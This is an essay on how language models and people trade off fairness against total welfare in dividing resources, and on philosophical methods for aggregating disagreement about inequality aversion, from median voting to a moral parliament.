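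The models could act on a concern for equality when told to. When they were instructed to care only about equality, a target weight of 1, their average estimated weight in the games was 0.98. This also shows that the method can detect such a concern. The models matched milder targets less closely. A target of −0.5, a moderate preference for inequality, produced an average estimate of −0.27.

Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game and each set of instructions, and they acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a unique separation of preferences from errors. Their most practical finding is that a model's behaviour in one game usually predicted its choices in another well, while the one-off tests often did not. An organisation that wants to know how a model will divide its resources should therefore test the model on something close to the real task.

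### Where models do split evenly

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found much more equal splits. They tested ten models that anyone can download, including versions of Mistral, Phi 4 and Llama 4, on the dictator game, in which one player divides a pot of money and the other can't retaliate. Most of the models offered close to half, though Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing. Cook and colleagues estimate that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

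The even splits are clear, but the comparison with people is doubtful because it again depends on separating preferences from errors. The formula behind the comparison has three unknowns: how much the model dislikes keeping more than the other player, how much it dislikes keeping less, and how random its choices are. The offers determine only two quantities, how quickly offers become rarer below half and how quickly they become rarer above half, so they can't show how strong the model's aversion to uneven splits is. For example, a weight of 1 on keeping more and 0.5 on keeping less predicts the same offers as a weight of 1.5 on each with twice as much randomness.

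The even splits also depended on the role assigned by the prompt. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended offering about 6% of the pot when it advised the player, but offered about 51% when it was the player. Llama 4 Scout's figures were about 1% and 45%. Models kept more when the prompt hid the social setting, for instance by presenting the decision as a currency exchange. Some models also cited research on such games when explaining their offers, so they may have been repeating descriptions of human play in their training data. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* likewise describes some play in a related game that maximises the model's own payoff, some that resembles human fairness and some that is altruistic.

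Models look strongly averse to inequality when they split a pot of money but indifferent to it in the earlier tasks. This may be because an even split of money is easy to see, while the earlier tasks required models to search through combinations or track twelve workers.

### A stricter standard than people apply

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) included a more recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra. The model plays one of four pirates who divide ten pieces of treasure, and either says whether its share is acceptable or decides whether to swap with another pirate. The researchers compared the answers with those of 150 people who had faced the same divisions.

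When they could see only their own share, people accepted 80% of the shares that met at least a weak standard of fairness, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33%. Most of the models nearly always accepted a division in which they wouldn't prefer anyone else's share, but they were much less willing than people to accept divisions that met only weaker standards. Most never made a swap that would give them a worse share and another pirate a better one, though a substantial fraction of people did. They made more than 80% of the available swaps that would leave neither pirate worse off, while people made fewer than half.

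The wording of the task influenced which standard the models used. Han and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of three older models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, these models usually compared it with an equal fraction of the treasure or with the other shares. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division already left them with nothing to envy. Changing the pirates to siblings or refugees made little difference. A designer who words the question may therefore choose a fairness standard without realising it.

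A strict standard can also harm the people a model represents. There is often no perfectly fair way to divide objects that can't be split, so someone has to accept an approximation. A model negotiating an inheritance for a family might reject a settlement that every member would have accepted.

GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model. Models agreed with people least when people disagreed with each other, which is when a group would most want help. Training on the human answers didn't solve this. One of the two models that Han and colleagues retrained improved mainly by giving the most common answer, and the other got much worse on questions about swapping. If 60% of a group would accept a division and 40% would reject it, a model that always accepts it matches the majority but doesn't show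 the disagreement that the group has to settle.

A language model that copied human choices perfectly could still divide resources in ways that people would accept from each other but not from a machine. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,658 participants. In the first, participants judged eight of the eleven possible ways to divide a sum less appropriate when a language model chose them on someone's behalf than when a human did. Those eight included every division that gave the larger share to the side making the division.

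## Whether people's judgements are evidence of the right trade-off

Han and colleagues compared language models' judgements with people's, but matching people's judgements is good only if those judgements are worth following. The same doubt applies to surveys, paid experiments and votes. They record what people think about the trade-off, but a group still has to decide how much those opinions should count.

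Confused respondents in Layard and Oparina's life satisfaction survey tended to value every improvement equally, which gave them an ε of −0.10, against 0.61 for people who fully understood the questions. This case helps to compare the possible answers because it isn't obvious whether an estimate of the public's ε should include the confused respondents.

### Public opinion as evidence about justice

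The political philosopher David Miller argues that theorists should test their theories of justice against what the public believes. He rejects what he calls the Armchair View, the idea that philosophers can work out what justice means by reflecting on how they themselves use the word. In *Who cares what the people think?* (Baderin, Busen and colleagues, 2018), an exchange between Miller and four critics, he argues that philosophers who do this reach conflicting answers and have no way to settle the disagreement.

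Philosophers are also an unusual group. Miller cites figures from 1999 in which 80% of American philosophers called themselves liberal and 5% conservative, compared with 18% and 37% of the general public. He suspects philosophers adjust their intuitions to fit theories they already hold. For example, few give desert the basic role it has in popular thinking, perhaps because they have already concluded that nobody is responsible enough for their actions to deserve anything.

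Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, raise the same worry about economists. Theorists often revise general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. If they use only the judgements of a "white, highly educated, male" professor with a high income, the result may reflect his position in society. Schokkaert and Tarroux therefore suggest including other people's judgements, although they deny that majority support alone makes a view right.

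Gaertner and Schokkaert argue in *Empirical social choice* (2012) that the axiomatic method makes it easier to use people's judgements as evidence. People can judge whether a single axiom is ethically acceptable without understanding the whole theory, and mathematics, not a survey, determines which rules follow from a set of axioms. On this view, the judgements of the many French respondents who rejected transfers from richer to poorer people would be evidence against the Pigou–Dalton principle, and so against every ε above zero.

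That evidence is weaker than it looks, because respondents may be thinking about something other than the spread of income. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that people care a lot about whether income differences come from effort or luck. Someone who rejects a transfer may assume that the richer person worked harder. Their answer would then reflect what they think the richer person deserves, and would be very little evidence about ε.

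Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium*, defends a narrower use of public opinion. She would use the public's judgements about particular cases but leave the principles to philosophers, because people without a theory to defend are more likely to judge a case on its merits. By that standard, a choice between two health programmes is better evidence than agreement with a slogan about helping the most disadvantaged. The life satisfaction survey falls somewhere in between, since its questions are about steps on a scale and don't describe any particular person.

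If public judgements are evidence, a researcher should leave out the confused respondents because their answers are unreliable. This raises the estimate from 0.48 to about 0.6. However, the researcher has to exclude people for misunderstanding the question, not for giving the same value to every step, because a convinced utilitarian would also give that answer. Excluding confused respondents also disproportionately removes less educated people, which makes the sample more like the professors whose bias the survey was supposed to correct.

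### Correcting for error and ill will

Harsanyi thought we should count only the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice. In his view, our duty to help other people get what they want comes from goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't require us to help that person hurt another. Harsanyi meant these as rules about which preferences go into people's utilities, but judgements about the trade-off can also rest on mistakes or spite.

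Researchers can sometimes correct for people's factual mistakes easily. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a study by Andreas Kuhn, who found that eastern Germans of every age wanted more redistribution than western Germans. The two groups agreed about how much inequality would be fair, but eastern Germans believed that wages were more unequal, so the difference seems to have come from their beliefs about wages rather than from values formed under communism. Kuhn could separate values from beliefs because the survey had asked about both actual and fair wages, which many surveys don't.

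Ill will is harder to identify from people's answers alone. Those who favoured levelling down in the health surveys may have envied the rich, or they may have believed that equality matters for its own sake. Excluding answers motivated by envy would lower the estimated ε, and excluding those motivated by contempt for the poor would raise it.

Thomas Schramme, one of Miller's critics, distinguishes formal checks on how someone formed a belief from substantive checks on what the belief is. Leaving out people who said the questions made no sense is a formal check, while leaving out everyone with a negative ε would be a substantive check and would bring the survey's results closer to what the researcher already thought.

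The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should correct opinions if opinions are what make something right. By analogy, a flat watch battery matters only because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Alice Baderin uses this objection against Miller, who holds that corrected public beliefs partly determine what justice is. Her own account assumes that public opinion is only evidence of an independent truth, which gives an obvious reason to correct it.

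Miller replies that he is looking for what people would believe if they thought their position through consistently. People who choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost can see that they have been inconsistent. That is a fair answer for inconsistencies people would recognise, but it is often hard to predict what they would think after correction. In a British study that Baderin cites, people objected to inheritance tax because it takes money from those who have worked hard for it. When someone pointed out that the heirs hadn't earned the money, they looked for another reason to oppose the tax, such as what families deserve.

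The confused respondents present the same problem. Replacing their −0.10 with 0.61 assumes that they would agree with people who are, on average, better educated if the question were clearer. It would be better to explain the question and ask them again, though Cookson and colleagues' experiment showed that an explanation can also influence the answer.

### Public opinion as a source of legitimacy

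A government may have good reason to follow public opinion even if the public is wrong. The exchange with Miller quotes the political theorist Adam Swift as saying that it is a mistake to give public opinion "any deeper or more constitutive role" in settling what justice really means. But in *Philosophy as democratic underlabour*, he argues that philosophers should offer their conclusions to fellow citizens, who decide whether to accept them. Governments force people to comply even with decisions they voted against. Giving everyone an equal say can help justify this, whether or not the majority is right.

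If an equal say is enough for legitimacy, the confused respondents count as much as anyone, and dropping them would be like cancelling a fifth of the votes in an election. Swift also considers a more demanding view, on which legitimacy depends on voters having an adequate sense of the values at stake. On that view, the government must ask these people a clearer question, and it still has no right to ignore them.

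A survey also has less authority than a vote, because the respondents didn't choose anything and nobody agreed to be bound by the result. Layard and Oparina call the strength of inequality aversion an ethical question with "no scientific answer", but they also describe their weights as "ethically grounded". The legitimacy argument supports that description only in the sense that an official who uses the weights can say they reflect the public's stated values. It doesn't let the official claim that 0.48 is the right value of ε.

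Swift acknowledges that some philosophers will think certain matters, typically grave injustices and violations of basic rights, are too important to leave to a vote. A philosopher who believes that nobody should fall below a minimum, whatever the majority's ε, can't consistently treat that belief as one opinion among many.

### Whether argument can do without opinion

Slavery was unjust even where it had widespread support. Swift and the philosopher G. A. Cohen conclude that what people find valuable can differ from what is valuable, so only argument can establish the right trade-off. The survey task gives this view some support. Someone judging how much a gain matters to a person at 3 thinks about that person's life, not about what other respondents will say. If the survey result made an answer correct, a conscientious respondent would have nothing to think about.

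On this view, respondents' answers aren't evidence of the right trade-off, whether or not the respondents were confused. An ε of 0.61 is no better justified than one of −0.10 until someone gives a reason for it.

The axioms don't fix the value of ε, and the arguments for narrowing its range rely on judgements about cases, such as whether (1,000, 4.1) is better than (4.2, 4.2). If a philosopher's reaction to that case counts as a reason, other people's reactions seem to count too. *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2016) also leaves open the possibility that public judgements deserve more weight than philosophers now give them.

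Argument therefore needs judgements about cases, and Baderin gives a good reason to collect them from more than a few philosophers. But this supports using public reactions to test a proposed rule much more than it supports estimating a precise ε from a survey, where the estimate changes with the format of the question.

### Five people, three policies

Even well-informed people with no ill will can disagree. Suppose five people must choose one of the three policies from the start, which give two other people utilities of (9, 1) under A, (5, 4) under B and (4.2, 4.2) under C. The five hold these values of ε:

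| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | Infinity |
| Preferred policy | A | A | B | B | C |

The result depends on how the group combines their views:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the median ε (0.5) | B |
| Use the mean ε (infinity) | C |
| Let each person vote for one policy | A and B tie with two votes each |

The mean favours C because one extreme view outweighs the other four. If the fifth person's ε were 100, the mean would be 21.1, which would still favour C. The mean also depends on the scale. If we express each view as ε/(1 + ε), which runs from 0 to 1, the average is 0.467. This converts back to an ε of 0.875, which favours B.

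Choosing a method requires deciding how much a few people's strong objections should count against the mild preferences of many, which is the kind of question ε was supposed to settle. If the five disagree about the method, they need another method to resolve that, and so on without end. By Arrow's theorem, no method of combining their rankings can satisfy all of his conditions.

### Letting the median person decide

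Layard and Oparina base their estimate on the median partly because they think it fits the idea that the median voter's view should be decisive. There is a good argument for using the median when a policy affects two people who count equally. As ε rises, the preference between any two options switches at most once, so the person with the median ε is always on the winning side of a majority vote. In the example, B beats A by three votes to two and C by four to one. People also gain nothing by exaggerating, since the fourth person could claim an ε of infinity without changing the median.

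This guarantee fails in larger populations, where preferences can switch more than once as ε rises. Suppose two policies give three people utilities of (13, 2, 2) and (8, 7, 1). The first has the higher total (17 against 16) and the higher minimum (2 against 1), while the second has the higher product (56 against 52). Three voters with ε values of 0, 1 and infinity would judge the policies by total, product and minimum respectively, so the median voter would prefer the second policy but lose by two votes to one.

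The median also ignores how much is at stake for everyone else. If the third of our five people had an ε of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the median would be 0.2 and A would win. By their own scores, the three people who favour A would rate it above B by 0.5, 0.31 and 0.12, while the other two would rate it below B by about 3.2 and 3. Someone who objects to A because it neglects the worst-off person is likely to object to using the median for similar reasons.

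### Talking until people agree

Deliberation could reduce the disagreement before a vote. Swift argues that philosophers can help by showing which disagreements concern goals and which concern facts or feasibility. Citizens who think they disagree about equality may find that their disagreement is about whether a tax will raise money.

The five people don't have to agree on ε, because B is best for any value between about 0.26 and 14.1. If discussion moved the second person from 0.2 to 0.3 and the fifth from infinity to 10, four of the five would favour B for different reasons. Baderin points out that legitimate political decisions often depend on leaving deeper divisions unexamined. Asking everyone to state and defend an exact ε could therefore make it harder to agree on a policy.

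Deliberation doesn't always lead different groups to the same trade-off. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups mostly chose to guarantee a minimum income, but they settled on very different amounts. A group also needs a rule for when to stop deliberating. Requiring unanimity lets one determined person block a decision, while majority rule gives the majority less reason to keep listening to the minority.

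### Accepting a fair procedure in advance

People who can't agree on an outcome may still agree on how to choose one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies this idea to the values that should govern AI systems. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true principles.

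Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop the idea that AI systems should follow principles that result from a fair process. They present it as an alternative to two common goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both goals are incomplete. For example, a chatbot that tries to help two library branches still needs some way to divide a budget between them. They also think that neither goal adequately addresses the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects.

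This is a good answer to who may decide, since an AI developer's confidence in its own ε is no reason for everyone else to accept that value. It also gives the losing side a reason to comply, because someone who agreed to a procedure before knowing the result can't reject the result merely because they dislike it.

But a fair process still requires deciding how much each person's claim counts. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's approach, considers people who disagree about values and have claims of different strengths. Following John Broome, it argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength.

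Suppose one person's utility is 9, another's is 1, and each could gain one more unit. If we measure the strength of a claim by its welfare weight, the worse-off person's claim is 9^ε times as strong. The claims are equal if ε is 0, but the worse-off person's is three times as strong if ε is 0.5 and nine times as strong if ε is 1. We therefore need a value for ε before we can use a procedure that respects claims in proportion to their strength.

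The five people could avoid this by giving everyone an equal vote, whatever their claims. But they may still disagree about how to combine the votes, because the person with an ε of infinity can see that averaging everyone's ε leads to C, and people with a low ε can see that A has its best chance if each person votes for one policy. They are more likely to agree if they choose the procedure before they know the policies or the spread of opinion. Agreement in advance can end the regress in practice, because nobody needs a further rule once everyone accepts the same one, but it can't prove that the rule was the right one.

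### Treating disagreement as uncertainty

An official who doesn't know which ε is right could treat the disagreement as uncertainty. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares several ways to act when more than one moral theory seems plausible. The official might give each of the five views a credence (her probability that it is correct) of 20%, although this amounts to an equal vote. If she has studied the arguments, her credences may differ from the shares of the public who hold each view.

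The simplest method is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Newberry and Ord object that the result depends on how we count theories. Someone who gives egoism 10% credence and splits the other 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism would have to follow egoism. The problem is worse for ε, because it can take any value and the credence in each exact value may be tiny. Choosing the policy that is most likely to be best avoids this, but in our example it again leaves A and B tied, because it ignores how much better one policy is than another.

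Maximising expected value takes those differences into account. For each policy, the official multiplies each theory's score by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. This requires a common scale for the theories. Suppose she has a credence of 80% in ε = 0 and 20% in ε = infinity. Utilitarians can score a policy by the average utility or by the total, and with two people both rank the policies in the same order:

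| Policy | Average | Total | Minimum | Expected score using the average | Expected score using the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 4.20 | 8.20 |
| B | 4.5 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 4.40 | 8.00 |
| C | 4.2 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 4.20 | 7.56 |

B is best if she uses the average, and A is best if she uses the total. Neither moral theory includes a rule for which scale to use when comparing it with the other.

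One proposed solution is to give each theory's best option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. A then wins with 0.80, against 0.49 for B and 0.20 for C. But if we add a policy that gives both people a utility of 1, it lowers the bottom of the utilitarian scale, so A, B and C all score well on it. B's expected score rises to 0.89 while A's stays at 0.80, so the official switches from A to B because of an option nobody would choose. Newberry and Ord report that other researchers favour equalising the variance of each theory's scores instead, but acknowledge that such methods can violate principles of decision theory.

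Maximising expected value can also give too much influence to theories with extreme stakes. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Someone maximising expected value might have to organise much of their life around this theory even if they thought it very unlikely.

Their alternative, which Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006, is an imaginary parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so a theory on which the stakes are extreme gets no extra votes. The delegates negotiate as though each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small groups. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

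With 20 delegates for each of our five views, the votes before bargaining would be 40 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C. The delegates for ε = 0.2 and ε = infinity can both do better by agreeing to vote for B. If delegates judge a lottery by its average score, the deal raises the expected score from 4.48 to 4.52 for the first group and from 2.84 to 3.40 for the second. B then wins with 80 votes, without anyone having to compare one theory's scores with another's.

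Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that expected value misses, but this is doubtful under the voting method they prefer. Suppose the only theories are ε = 0 (utilitarian) and ε = infinity (maximin), and the options are A, C and a compromise of (5.8, 3). The compromise has an average of 4.4 and a minimum of 3, so each side prefers it to the other side's favourite. Without a deal, the utilitarian delegates expect an average above 4.4 if they hold over 25% of the seats, and the maximin delegates expect a minimum above 3 if the utilitarians hold under 37.5%. At least one of these conditions always holds, so at least one side would refuse to move all its votes to the compromise. Such a deal would work only if the delegates disliked the risk of losing.

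The parliament can also make inconsistent choices, because with three equally likely theories its preferences can form a cycle, as in the earlier example of majority voting. If it considered every decision at once, it would avoid sequences of choices that all the theories regard as worse than an available alternative, but Newberry and Ord admit that this would be too complex to guide anyone.

The regress also returns when someone has to choose the parliament's rules. Newberry and Ord note that following the most probable theory is like giving the largest party absolute power, while maximising expected value is like asking delegates to score each option and adding up the scores. They concede that fully specifying an acceptable parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.
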